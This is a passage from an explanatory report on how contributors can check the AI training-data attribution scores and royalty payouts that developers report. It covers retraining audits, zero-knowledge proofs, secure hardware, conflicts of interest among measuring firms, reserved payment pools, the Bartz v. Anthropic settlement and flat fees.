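To use this test, the auditor has to find the error of the best scores without calculating those scores. Karchmer and colleagues adapt a 2022 method by Saunshi and others for this. The auditor picks a random group by flipping a coin for each contributor. It then forms a second group by keeping each flip with some probability and flipping again otherwise. It trains a model on each group, multiplies the two utilities, and averages the products over many pairs of groups.

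In the example with A, B and C, the average product would be:

| Chance of keeping each coin flip | Average product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 |
| 0.1 | 0.2556 |
| 0.2 | 0.2614 |
| 1 (the same group twice) | 0.3150 |

The first three averages fit the curve 0.25 + 0.055*r* + 0.01*r*², where *r* is the chance of keeping a flip. The 0.25 is the square of the baseline. The 0.055 is the sum of the squared best scores, the part of the variation that a forecast can explain. Subtracting both from 0.315 leaves 0.01, the error of the best possible forecast, which the auditor has found without knowing any contributor's score.

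However, the averages differ only slightly, so the auditor needs on the order of 1/ε³ retrainings to measure them precisely enough, or roughly a million if ε is 0.01.

### A test in two messages

Karchmer and colleagues reduce the auditor's work by having the developer do most of the retraining. With ε set to 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, their procedure works as follows:

1. The auditor picks about a million random groups, in pairs as above, and a random seed for training a model on each one. It secretly marks about 10,000 of them for checking, then sends the developer all the groups and seeds.
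2. The developer trains the million models and sends back their parameters, together with its attribution scores.
3. The auditor retrains the 10,000 marked models and rejects the scores if any of them doesn't match the developer's version.
4. If they all match, the auditor uses the developer's models to estimate the lowest possible error.
5. The auditor picks another 10,000 or so groups that the developer has never seen, retrains the model on each, and measures the error of the reported scores. It accepts the scores if this error is close enough to the lowest possible one.

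A dishonest developer might send false models in step 2 to make the lowest possible error look higher than it is, so that bad scores seem nearly optimal. The secret checks cover one model in a hundred. If the developer fakes 500 models, it has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. If it fakes only 100, the chance is more than a third, but 100 false results in a million barely change the averages. Karchmer and colleagues prove that the estimate stays accurate with so few fakes.

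The test has two proven guarantees. Completeness means that an honest developer with the best possible scores will very probably pass. Soundness means that a developer whose scores have an excess error above ε will very probably fail, whatever it sends the auditor and however much computing power it has. The auditor can choose the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, and reducing it from 5% to 0.5% takes less than twice as many retrainings.

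The auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² retrainings, however many contributors there are. Similarly, an opinion poll's margin of error depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. Each retraining takes longer with more data, though.

Because the checks are secret, the test convinces only the auditor who chose them. Ngo and Kim (2026) note in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* that AI providers may refuse to repeat such an exchange because of the cost, so everyone else would have to trust a single verifier. They propose publishing a certificate that anyone can check later, though they designed it for general statistical algorithms, not for attribution.

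### Why small contributors get little protection

The excess error combines all the contributors' scores, and squaring makes small changes almost vanish. The table shows how many retrainings an auditor would need to detect different kinds of underpayment, again ignoring constants:

| What the developer does | Excess error | Auditor's retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Halves four scores of 0.10 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
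| Lowers 100 scores by 0.002 each | 0.0004 | about 6 million |
| Reduces one score of 0.01 to zero | 0.0001 | 100 million |

In the first two rows, the developer removes the same total, 0.20, from contributors' scores. The second case is about 600 times harder to detect because it spreads the loss over more people.

An auditor who works with an ε of 0.01 therefore can't protect any single contributor whose score is below 0.10, because the developer could set that score to zero and the excess error would still be less than 0.01. The developer could also do this to almost 100 contributors at once if each had a score of 0.01.

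Scores of 0.01 aren't unusually low. The squared best scores can't add up to more than the variance of the utility, which is at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if 10,000 songwriters matter equally, none can have a score above 0.005. Detecting that the developer had paid one of them nothing would take more than a billion retrainings. Soundness is a strong guarantee about the scores as a whole but gives an individual songwriter almost no assurance.

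### Testing a single score directly

An auditor can protect a small contributor with less computation by testing that contributor's score on its own. If a fair coin flip decides whether each contributor's work is included in training, the score is half the difference between the average utility of models trained with the work and the average utility of models trained without it. An auditor could estimate this to within about 0.01 with 10,000 retrainings, whereas detecting a missing score of 0.01 from the excess error would take 100 million.

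The same models can be used to test other contributors, since each model is trained on data from a random half of them. Ngo and Kim prove that, for statistical algorithms in general, the number of samples needed to check many averages grows only logarithmically with the number of averages. If this applies to attribution scores, testing 1,000 contributors would take about seven times as many retrainings as testing one, or 70,000. But an auditor who did this would have recalculated every score to within 0.01, which is the work the test was supposed to avoid.

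The developer could do most of that retraining too. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) prove that an auditor with help from an untrusted model owner can certify an average to within a margin *g* using on the order of 1/*g* evaluations of its own, instead of 1/*g*². They also prove that the auditor can't do this with fewer.

Their paper covers measures such as accuracy and fairness, but its reasoning seems to apply to a contributor's score too. The developer would train 10,000 models on groups chosen by the auditor and report their utilities. Because each utility is between 0 and 1, the developer would have to misreport at least 1% of them to move the score by 0.01. An auditor who retrained 100 randomly chosen models would catch misreporting at that 1% level about 63% of the time, and one who retrained 300 would catch it about 95%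 of the time.

This method works only if the developer and the auditor get nearly the same result when they repeat a training run. In Couteau and colleagues' analysis, the test's margin of error has to be more than twice the average disagreement between their results. If honest repeats differed by 0.005 on average, this method could not test a score to within 0.01.

A collecting society with enough computing power could produce its own scores to compete with the developer's. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies how a referee can choose the more accurate of two models with help from two competing parties, at least one of which is honest. Both sets of scores are forecasts, so a referee could in principle use this method to choose between them.

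The referee would pick random groups and ask both sides for the result of retraining on each one. If they disagreed, it would retrain the model on one disputed group and rely on whichever side had given the right answer. The referee would need to retrain the model only once, but the society would have to do so thousands of times, and its members would pay for the computation.

### What both sides have to agree on first

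All these tests check scores against an agreed training procedure. Karchmer and colleagues assume that the developer and the auditor share the training data, the model's architecture, the training objective, the rule for when training stops and the output to be explained. The contract has to specify all of these, including any post-training, before the developer sees the scores.

The auditor needs the complete dataset to train on random groups, and getting it is difficult if part of it belongs to other licensors who expect confidentiality. Training on the developer's computers would solve that problem, but the auditor would then have to make sure the developer could not alter the runs.

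The two sides need a rule for deciding when two trained models count as the same. Because repeated training on graphics processors may not produce exactly the same parameters, Karchmer and colleagues suggest comparing the models' outputs or final losses within a tolerance. They also suggest using cryptographic fingerprints where training is exactly repeatable. Sending fingerprints and utilities instead of parameters would greatly reduce data transfer, since the parameters of a million 8-billion-parameter models would take up 16 petabytes.

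The auditor can use each retrained model to test many outputs, which makes agreeing on the output less of a burden. Karchmer and colleagues show that the number of retrainings grows logarithmically with the number of outputs, so testing the scores for a million generated songs would take roughly five times as many retrainings as testing them for one.

### What the retraining would cost

Retraining full-sized commercial models is far too expensive for any of these tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, when the most expensive single runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At $100 million per run, 10,000 retrainings would cost $1 trillion, and even 100 would cost $10 billion.

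Checking a training run is also unlikely to take less computation than repeating it. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying that someone trained a model as they said, includes a full training run of its own as a reference. In tests on very small networks, it took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining.

The alternative is to calculate and test the scores on a small stand-in model. Willison (2026) quotes the price of training a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as about $73 for three hours on eight graphics processors. At that price, the tests would cost approximately:

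| Test | Auditor's retraining | Developer's retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Excess error of 0.01 | $1.5 million | $73 million |
| Single score, to within 0.01 | $22,000 | $730,000 |

The first row includes both the 10,000 secret checks and the 10,000 new groups, and neither row includes constant factors. Even on a stand-in model, testing the excess error would cost more than a $1 million payment pool. A collecting society could afford to test a single score, but that test relies on an untested extension of Couteau and colleagues' result.

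Contributors would also need evidence that a smaller stand-in model gives the right scores. *Small-to-Large Generalization* compared language models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, training each size on ten different selections of text. The choice of text affected the errors of both sizes in similar ways, even though the smaller models used 175 times less compute. Models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less, poorly predicted the larger models' errors on two of the six test sets. In a separate test on image classifiers, the rank correlation between TRAK's forecasts and the large model's results fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from models up to 1,000 times smaller.

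These results are encouraging for large changes in the data, but a $100 million model costs more than a million times as much as a $73 one. The language models' training data also differed by whole collections of text, such as Wikipedia, rather than by one author's books. A correlation of 0.21 is already low, so the small loss of accuracy in the image test is weak evidence that a stand-in could divide money fairly.

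If the contract fixes how the stand-in model is trained, the developer can't reduce the royalties it owes by post-training the commercial model. But contributors' payments would no longer be tied directly to the model that earns the money.

Recalculating the scores with recent attribution methods may take less computation than testing them. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) traces an output's dependence on every training example back through each step of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAGIC's scores almost perfectly predict the effect of removing training data, and that scoring one output takes about as much computation as one training run. The paper's own methods combine many outputs in each pass to approximate all their scores in fewer passes. The paper tests these methods on an image classifier and a language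 model with 92 million parameters.

On a stand-in model that cost $73 to train, an auditor could score 1,000 outputs with MAGIC for very roughly $73,000, a twentieth of what the excess-error test would cost. This would give every contributor's score, however small. The auditor would still need all the training data and would have to reproduce the developer's training run exactly, including its random numbers. The contract would have to specify MAGIC's kind of score, which measures the effect of small changes to the full dataset, while the coin-flip tests average over groups containing about half of the contributors.

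## What can a cryptographic proof show about a payout?

A zero-knowledge proof would let contributors check scores without the training data or the computing power needed to recalculate them. The party that calculates the scores also produces a proof that it followed the agreed formula on fixed inputs, and anyone can check the proof without seeing those inputs.

ZK-Value, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, produces such proofs for data marketplaces. In their example, several hospitals sell patient data to a drug company, and a marketplace operator divides the company's $1 million among them by Shapley value. The operator moves 5% of the money, or $50,000, from a small rural hospital to a large hospital that is its client. If the rural hospital should have received $80,000, it gets $30,000 and can't tell that anything is wrong. The regulator isn't allowed to see the patient records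 it would need to recalculate the scores, and the company has no standing to audit the payouts. The hospitals correspond to contributors, and the operator to the attributor.

### Commitments and proofs

A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes a set of data without revealing it. A common way to make one is to fingerprint each record, combine the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprint each pair, and repeat until only one remains. Changing any record changes the final fingerprint. The owner of 1,024 records can later reveal one of them along with ten intermediate fingerprints, and anyone can confirm that the record was in the original set. Somebody might still guess a record and check whether its fingerprint matches, so the owner also mixes a random number into each record before fingerprinting it.

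A proof then has to connect the commitment to a result. Many systems use a procedure called sumcheck, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe as one of three building blocks that dominate proofs about neural networks. Suppose an operator has committed to a hidden table with two rows, 3 and 1 in the first and 4 and 2 in the second, and states that the total is 10:

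1. The operator sends the formula 4 + 2*x*, which gives the first row's total when *x* is 0 and the second row's when *x* is 1. The verifier checks that 4 + 6 = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say *x* = 5, for which the formula gives 14. The operator extends each column in a straight line to this imaginary row, which contains 8 and 6, and sends the formula 8 − 2*y* for its two entries. The verifier checks that 8 + 6 = 14.
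3. The verifier picks another random number, say *y* = 3, for which the formula gives 2. The operator opens the commitment at that one point, and the verifier checks that the value is 2.

If the operator gave the total as 11, it would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line almost never matches the true one at a point chosen at random from a very large range. Each round halves the table, so a sum of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds.

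The operator can also run the procedure alone by deriving the "random" numbers from a fingerprint of everything it has sent so far. This produces a file that anyone can check later, whereas a retraining test convinces only the auditor who chose its secret checks.

### What each party learns

ZK-Value works in four phases:

1. **Setup.** Someone generates the public settings that all later proofs use. This happens once.
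2. **Commit.** Each hospital sends its records to the operator and publishes a commitment to them. The drug company does the same with its test records, which define what counts as useful data.
3. **Valuate.** The operator calculates a score for every patient record and produces one proof that the scores follow from the committed data.
4. **Open.** Each hospital receives the scores of its own records and evidence linking them to its commitment.

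| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own records' scores, and whether the proof is valid |
| Drug company | Whether the proof is valid |
| Regulator or journalist | Whether the proof is valid, but no hospital's scores |
| Operator | All the patient records, test records and scores |

The rural hospital makes three checks. It recomputes the commitment from its own records, which exposes an operator that used different data. It recomputes a commitment to the scores it received, which exposes invented scores. It also checks the proof, which exposes a false step between the data and the scores. Together, these checks would catch an operator that moved the $50,000 by altering scores.

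However, the proof covers scores, not dollars. To confirm that $80,000 is correct, the hospital would also need the total of all the hospitals' scores. A system for paying royalties should include that total in the proof, since this would mean proving just one more sum.

The privacy is also limited, because the operator sees every patient record, and Wang and colleagues note in an appendix that the last phase is formally zero-knowledge only with an extra step. Songs and books are usually public, so an AI royalty scheme would need secrecy mainly for the model, customers' prompts and unpublished works.

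### Why ZK-Value sorts records into buckets

KNN-Shapley scores are quick to calculate but take a lot of computation to prove. With 9,000 training records and 1,000 test records, the operator has to prove that it calculated 9 million distances correctly and sorted them in the right order. Sorting requires comparing numbers, which takes many more steps to prove than adding or multiplying them.

Wang and colleagues replaced the distances with groups of similar records. Each record is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. Each point falls on one side or the other of a random plane through that space, and ten planes sort the records into 1,024 buckets. Similar records usually land in the same bucket. The operator repeats this with 16 sets of planes and averages the results, because one set might separate two similar records by chance.

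The training records in a test record's bucket then vote on its label, and the utility is the fraction that vote correctly. This makes the Shapley values depend on only two counts, the number of training records in the bucket (*M*) and the number with the right label (*R*). For buckets of two or more records, the formulas are:

**score with the right label = H ÷ M − (R − 1)(H − 1) ÷ [M(M − 1)]**

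**score with the wrong label = − R(H − 1) ÷ [M(M − 1)]**

H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*M*. In a bucket with three training records, two of them correctly labelled, H is 1.83. Each correct record scores 0.47 and the wrong one scores −0.28. The three scores add up to two-thirds, the fraction of correct votes.

The operator now has to prove the bucket counts instead of the distances. A direct approach would need 144 million entries across the 16 sets to record whether each training record shares a bucket with each test record. ZK-Value instead commits to the counts for 16,384 buckets and a few numbers per training record in each set. In a test on 10,000 artificial records, switching to the direct approach raised the proving time from 11.9 to 129.5 seconds.

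Proving time changed by less than 7% when Wang and colleagues increased the test set from 32 to 4,096 records. A larger test set matters for royalties because a small one makes it easier to pick examples that favour some contributors.

### How well it works

Wang and colleagues used 12 standard datasets, ten of them tables of up to 10,000 records and two of them collections of 50,000 and 60,000 images. To check whether the scores made sense, they corrupted 10% of the training records and looked at whether those records scored lowest. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC reported for membership tests, is here the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted record scores below a randomly chosen clean one.

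When records were corrupted with wrong labels, ZK-Value's AUROC, which measures how well a method finds bad data, was within 0.033 of exact KNN-Shapley's on every dataset. Wang and colleagues state the same limit for records with distorted measurements, but their results show larger gaps, with ZK-Value ahead by 0.156 on one dataset and behind by 0.076 on another. Two methods with the same AUROC could still divide the money among good contributors quite differently.

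The proofs were much faster than the alternatives. On a 64-core server with 256 gigabytes of memory, three of the results were:

| Dataset | Proof of exact KNN-Shapley | Direct proof of bucket scores | ZK-Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme (5,404 records) | 32 seconds | 80 seconds | 6 seconds |
| apsfail (10,000 records) | Out of memory | 735 seconds | 11 seconds |
| CIFAR10 (50,000 images) | Out of memory | Out of memory | 38 minutes |

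ZK-Value's main reported speed-up, 12.6 to 68.1 times, is over a direct proof of its own bucket scores. Compared with a proof of exact KNN-Shapley, it was about 4 to 20 times faster on the seven datasets where that proof finished. Checking a proof always took less than 4.6 seconds, but the proof files ranged from 356 megabytes to about 1.2 gigabytes, which an institution such as a hospital can handle more easily than an individual contributor such as a poet.

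For AI royalties, ZK-Value has the same main limitation as KNN-Shapley. Its scores measure influence on a vote among similar records, not on the trained model. Wang and colleagues leave influence functions and generative models to future work.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival system, ZK-DaVal, which Wang and colleagues call ZK-DV. Each data seller proves its own score, which the system derives from the gradients of the buyer's model during training. The payer therefore doesn't calculate the score, but every seller has to run a prover. According to Wang and colleagues, the largest reported test used 256 images and took about 50 minutes per seller, and the buyer has to disclose its test data. They also found that this type of score was worse at finding wrong labels, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.81 compared with 0.59 to 0.995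 for KNN-Shapley. These figures come from a competitor, but if the score is weak, a proof of it would be of limited use.

### Proofs for language models

Proving anything about a language model takes a great deal of computation. Xia and colleagues reviewed the field in November 2026 and sorted existing systems into proofs of a model's output, proofs of training steps, and proofs of some property of the training or the finished model. None of the systems they reviewed proves that influence scores were computed correctly.

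Low-rank fine-tuning, which changes a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model alone, takes the least compute to prove of any kind of training. Proving one step on a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. A run of 10,000 steps would therefore take between two weeks and a month to prove on one graphics processor. Another system proves a step in 17 to 31 seconds, but uses two to four processors.

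Proving influence scores might cost about as much per passage, because the calculation starts with a gradient for each piece of training text. If each gradient took two minutes to prove, 100,000 passages would take one processor about 140 days and cost roughly $10,000 at $3 an hour. This estimate is rough because it assumes small gradients, like those in low-rank fine-tuning, and leaves out the Hessian. A developer would also have to repeat the work for each new model. Still, the estimate suggests that a large payment pool could cover the cost if someone built the system.

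The closest existing design is ZkAudit, which the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes. The developer commits to its training data and model and proves that training on the data produced the model. An auditor can later request any calculation on the committed data and model, along with a proof of the result. An attribution score is one such calculation. But the developer must first prove the training run, and according to the survey, training is a long, often random computation that is far larger than a single use of the model.

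In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have the developer prove how well a finished model predicts a text, instead of proving how the model was trained. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the text, and the proof does not reveal the model. Proving the main operations for a 512-token passage took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof gives no evidence of which data trained the model, but it could still help contributors, as the last part of this section explains.

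### Secure hardware as an alternative

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's operating system can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how an outsider can check which program is running, a process called attestation. The chip fingerprints the software when it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If contributors and the developer had agreed on an attribution program, the signature would show that the developer had run that program unmodified.

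Until recently, this protection existed mostly on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected graphics processor and repeats a random selection of them in the protected area. Newer graphics processors have the protection built in. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses one to attest training, fine-tuning and the model's answers. It fingerprints each training record as it reads it, so a developer can't swap the data after the check.

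Chantasantitam and colleagues' system added 5.6% to the time needed to train a small language model and at most 2.3% to the time needed to fine-tune models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, whereas cryptographic proofs increase the time roughly a thousandfold. Its signed records can link a dataset to the model trained on it, and that model to an answer it gave. The system does not cover attribution, but it is designed to let others add new kinds of calculation. The researchers tested it on a single graphics processor and left training across many machines to future work.

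However, contributors have to trust the hardware, which the developer may own. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, and Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that attackers with physical access to a machine have broken the protections of all three major chipmakers. A licence could reduce this risk by requiring attribution to run in a data centre that neither the developer nor the collecting society controls.

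### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a developer could prove influence scores for its language model and the resulting payouts. The proof would cover some of the five things that contributors take on trust better than others:

| Link in the payout chain | What a valid proof would establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue counted | Nothing | Whether the developer left out receipts |
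| Works included | The scores use the committed works | Whether those are all the works the model trained on |
| Method and settings | The attributor followed the agreed method | Whether the method measures influence well |
| Model measured | The scores come from the committed model | Whether customers use that model, and whether the developer shaped it to lower scores |
| Reported arithmetic | The payouts follow from the scores | Nothing, if the proof extends to the dollar amounts |

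Each contributor can confirm that their own files are in the training set the developer committed to. They can't tell whether the developer padded that set with royalty-free recordings or also trained on pirated copies left out of it. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a study from TU Delft, used data on credit-card customers to test proofs that a record belongs to a committed training set. Each proof took 4.5 milliseconds regardless of the dataset's size, but ensuring that the data commitments are consistent remains an open problem. A proof of training data would help a collecting society look for hidden works, though it could miss small additions.

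A developer can prove that it calculated influence correctly even if its measure of influence is poor. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found that adding noise to the test data pushes the Shapley values of training examples towards zero. A developer that paid a fixed amount per point of Shapley value could therefore lower payouts by committing to a noisy test set, and the proof would still be valid. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could also choose whichever method supports their claims. Contributors therefore still need a contract that fixes the method and the test data.

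A developer could commit to one model and serve customers another. Proofs of output can rule this out by tying each answer to the committed model. They are also becoming fast enough to use. Xia and colleagues cite a company that proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. The developer wouldn't have to prove every answer. It could commit to a log of everything it had served, and an auditor could pick ten entries at random for it to prove. If the developer had used a different model for half the entries, it would have only a 0.1% chance of passing. The auditor would still need to compare the log with some customers' own copies of their answers.

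If a developer shaped its model to lower influence scores, as in the NanoGPT experiment, a proof would certify the reduced payout. An auditor could still use Liang and colleagues' method to check, without seeing the model, whether post-training had made it unusually bad at predicting royalty-free books. The developer would commit to two versions of the model, from before and after post-training. The auditor would then choose passages from public-domain books, and the developer would prove how well each version predicted them.

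## Does an independent measurer or a fixed payment pool remove the conflict of interest?

A proof can show that a developer followed the agreed formula, but the developer still saves money whenever the formula gives contributors less. Two arrangements are meant to remove that incentive. Contributors can insist that someone else measure influence, or the developer can commit to paying out a fixed total, however it is divided among contributors.

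### A record company buys the measuring firm

On 10 June 2026, Warner Music Group agreed to buy Sureel, STIM's preferred attributor. Sureel's software creates what Warner Music Group (2026) calls "AI DNA" for each song, breaking the song into parts and tracing how AI models use them. Sureel also sells compliance reports and tracks AI copies of artists' voices and likenesses. The companies did not disclose the terms (Wieduwilt, 2026).

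Warner is also one of the largest potential recipients of AI royalties, since its publishing arm alone has more than a million copyrights. In November 2025, Warner settled its lawsuits against the music generators Suno and Udio and licensed music to both (Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*). The Udio deal covers recordings and compositions (Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio*, 2025). If Sureel measured influence for a service like these, Warner would own the firm that decides how much Warner and its rivals receive.

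Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said buying Sureel would help keep the creative community in control of its work. Warner also promised that Sureel would remain a "standalone platform" serving the wider industry. A record company is in one way a better owner than a developer, because it gains when the total paid to contributors rises. Sureel would also lose customers if other rights holders caught it favouring Warner.

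Sureel had long argued for independent third-party attribution, according to *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤* (陳, 2026) in the Taiwanese magazine iThome. The article also relays a *Billboard* report that some researchers doubt anyone can determine a single song's contribution to a model trained on tens of millions of works. That doubt makes it more important who owns the measurer, because a measurer can choose among several defensible methods when nobody can establish the right answer.

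An experiment in *What's a Credit Worth?* shows how much royalties can depend on the method used to measure influence. The researchers trained an audio generator further on the catalogues of 22 artists, then scored the artists with two methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK. The methods were about equally good at ranking artists, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly a thousand. Several artists scored above zero under one method and below zero under the other. If the payment rule set negative scores to zero, those artists would earn royalties under one method and nothing under the other.

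A Warner-owned firm could therefore choose a method that favors Warner without falsifying anything. If the choice raised Warner's share of a $1 million pool from 30% to 33%, Warner would gain $30,000 and the other rights holders would lose it. Having another firm score Warner's songs would not solve this, because Sureel could still raise Warner's share by lowering everyone else's scores. Sureel's data could also help Warner in negotiations by showing how much each rival's catalogue influences a model. The announcement mentions no outside directors, no barrier between Sureel's data and Warner's licensing staff, and no outside review of the scores.

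In July, Sureel announced a partnership with Symphonic, which distributes music for independent artists and labels. Symphonic's clients can choose to include their music in Sureel's licensed datasets, and Sureel will tie their payments to measured contribution, according to WebWire's *Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution Unlock "Fair AI" Licensing Revenue*. The announcement doesn't name Warner, but it links to Warner's website as its source. Warner competes for the same clients through its own distribution business, ADA. In April it also agreed to buy Revelator, which handles royalty accounting for independent labels, so Warner companies could both measure a label's share and prepare its royalty statements. Symphonic signed after the purchase, which suggests that at least some independent companies accept the arrangement.

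### Who appoints the measurer and who can dismiss it?

A firm that no record company or developer owns still has customers to please. SOCAN has approved Musical AI as an attribution partner, but the two do not appear to have published who will pay for the measurements or who can end the arrangement. Those terms affect a measurer's incentives as much as ownership does:

| Who controls the measurer | How it could gain from biased scores | Who would lose |
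|---|---|---|
| The developer does the measuring | It pays outside contributors less | All outside contributors |
| The developer hires an outside firm | The firm keeps a customer that likes low bills | All outside contributors |
| A collecting society hires an outside firm | The firm keeps a customer that wants to please its biggest members | The developer and smaller members |
| A record company owns the firm | The owner's share rises | Other rights holders |

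STIM's approval requirement lets the society reject a firm it distrusts. But if STIM approved three firms and left the choice to the developer, the developer could pick the one that gave the lowest scores. Under a better contract, both sides would appoint the firm for a fixed term, neither could dismiss it alone, and its fee wouldn't depend on the scores. The developer could pay that fee separately from royalties, as streaming services do for the MLC's audits.

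Even if the measurer were completely independent, the developer would still control the model. In the NanoGPT experiment, the measurer was independent, but post-training still cut the authors' share from 72% to 26%.

### A pool that the developer cannot win back

The developer gained in that experiment because its royalty-free books could absorb part of the payment. In a reserved pool, only outside contributors can receive money. The table applies the experiment's shares to a pool of $1 million:

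| | Contributors receive before post-training | Contributors receive after post-training | Developer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open pool, measured with TRAK | $720,000 | $260,000 | $460,000 |
| Open pool, measured with LoGra | $720,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Reserved pool, either method | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

A developer would not give up the extra $280,000 for free, so it would probably offer a reserved pool of $720,000 instead. Contributors who accepted would get the same total as under an honest measurement, and post-training could not reduce it. But the total would no longer depend on their influence. If the next model relied on their work for 90% of its output, they would still receive $720,000 until they could renegotiate.

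Reserving the pool makes it safer to let the developer measure influence, but not to let a Warner-owned measurer do it. If the pool were open, Warner could gain by finding influence that the developer had missed, which would help other contributors too. Once the pool is reserved, every extra dollar for Warner comes from another contributor.

The developer may still care who gets the money. Suppose a record company has a 20% share of a reserved pool of $1 million and also sells the developer a separate licence. The developer could choose settings that raise the share to 30%, worth an extra $100,000, in return for a $60,000 discount on the other licence. The record company would gain $40,000 and the developer $60,000, at the expense of the other contributors. The developer could also hold down the pay of an author who was suing it. Keating and colleagues describe a version of their method that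 targets one author by training the model further on that author's work alone. The money withheld from that author would go to the other contributors in the pool, who would have little reason to complain.

A developer could also get its own works into the pool by buying a catalogue or registering songs through a subsidiary. The contract should exclude works owned by the developer and its affiliates and require the developer to disclose its other deals with contributors.

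If the pool is a percentage of revenue, the developer can shrink it by counting less revenue, as in the disputes over bundles. A fixed sum prevents this but does not grow with the business. If revenue rose from $10 million to $30 million, a 10% pool would grow from $1 million to $3 million, while a fixed pool would stay at $1 million. Contributors could ask for whichever is larger, so that the pool could grow with revenue but undercounting could not reduce it below the fixed sum.

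A fixed pool also changes which data the developer wants. Once it has committed the money, each additional licensed song costs it nothing, so it may invite as many contributors as possible. If the number of songs grew from 10,000 to 40,000, the average payment would fall from $100 to $25. When the contract ended, the developer could train its next model on public-domain or commissioned music and avoid the $1 million payment. Contributors can't prevent that, but the contract can require payments for as long as the developer earns money from a model trained on their work.

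### Equal pay per work

A reserved pool still needs a rule for dividing it. The simplest is to pay the same for every work, as STIM does with its training money. The settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic* applies this rule on a much larger scale. Authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for downloading books from two pirate libraries. A federal judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out its terms.

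Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for a list of 482,460 books. By 16 April, owners had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%. An author can check the payment with a few public figures:

**($1.5 billion − fees and expenses) ÷ books claimed = payment per book**

Before fees and expenses, the payment is $3,405 per book. Every $44 million in costs reduces it by about $100. The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million, but the judge considered that a windfall and based their fee on the hours they had worked. The Authors Guild notes that every dollar not spent on fees stays in the fund for authors.

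The fund works like a reserved pool because none of it goes back to Anthropic. If Anthropic got a refund for unclaimed books, it would gain whenever an author missed the notice. At the original figure of about $3,109 a book, the refund for the 41,970 unclaimed books would have been roughly $130 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that fewer claims instead mean higher payments for the other authors. That gives claimants a reason to hope that others don't come forward, but the independent administrator found working addresses for possible owners of 99.5% of the listed books.

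The main disputes were about the list. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifier, such as an ISBN, and timely registration with the U.S. Copyright Office. Owners of books outside the list receive nothing but keep their right to sue, and they raised the most substantial objections, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). The list counts books by registration number, so a book with several claim numbers counts only once. If an author and publisher disagree about how to split a payment, a court-appointed official can make a final decision.

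The settlement is simple because it ignores influence, so a bestseller and a forgotten monograph earn the same amount. Anthropic stated that it had not used the pirated files to train any commercially released language model, so a payment based on the files' influence on those models would have been zero. The settlement compensates owners for past copying, and they can still sue over what the models produce.

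Equal pay per work would be harder to protect from abuse in a scheme that accepts new works. Suppose 10,000 songs share $1 million and a contributor adds 1,000 machine-made tracks. That contributor would collect about $90,900, and the payment for each genuine song would fall from $100 to about $91. Nobody could do this in the *Bartz* case because the books had to be registered before the dispute began. A continuing scheme would need a similar test of which works qualify, or a limit on how many each contributor can submit.

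### Flat fees

A flat fee is even easier to check, since the contributor only has to compare the contract with a bank statement. It also suits people who dislike uncertain income. If a musician would accept a guaranteed $8,000 instead of a royalty that averages $10,000 but varies widely with noisy scores, the developer can offer the $8,000 and save $2,000 on average. *What's a Credit Worth?* proves that, in its basic model, a developer that cares only about profit will always choose a flat fee for this reason.

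The paper then considers how large a royalty should be if the contract also aims to match pay to contribution:

**royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion**

The royalty rate here is the share of a catalogue's attributed revenue that its owner receives. Informativeness measures how well changes in the score predict changes in the true contribution. It normally ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a perfect measure), and is 0.5 if the true contribution and the noise vary equally. With an informativeness of 0.5 and a risk aversion of 2, which the paper treats as typical, the royalty rate would be 25% and a fixed fee would make up the rest of the pay.

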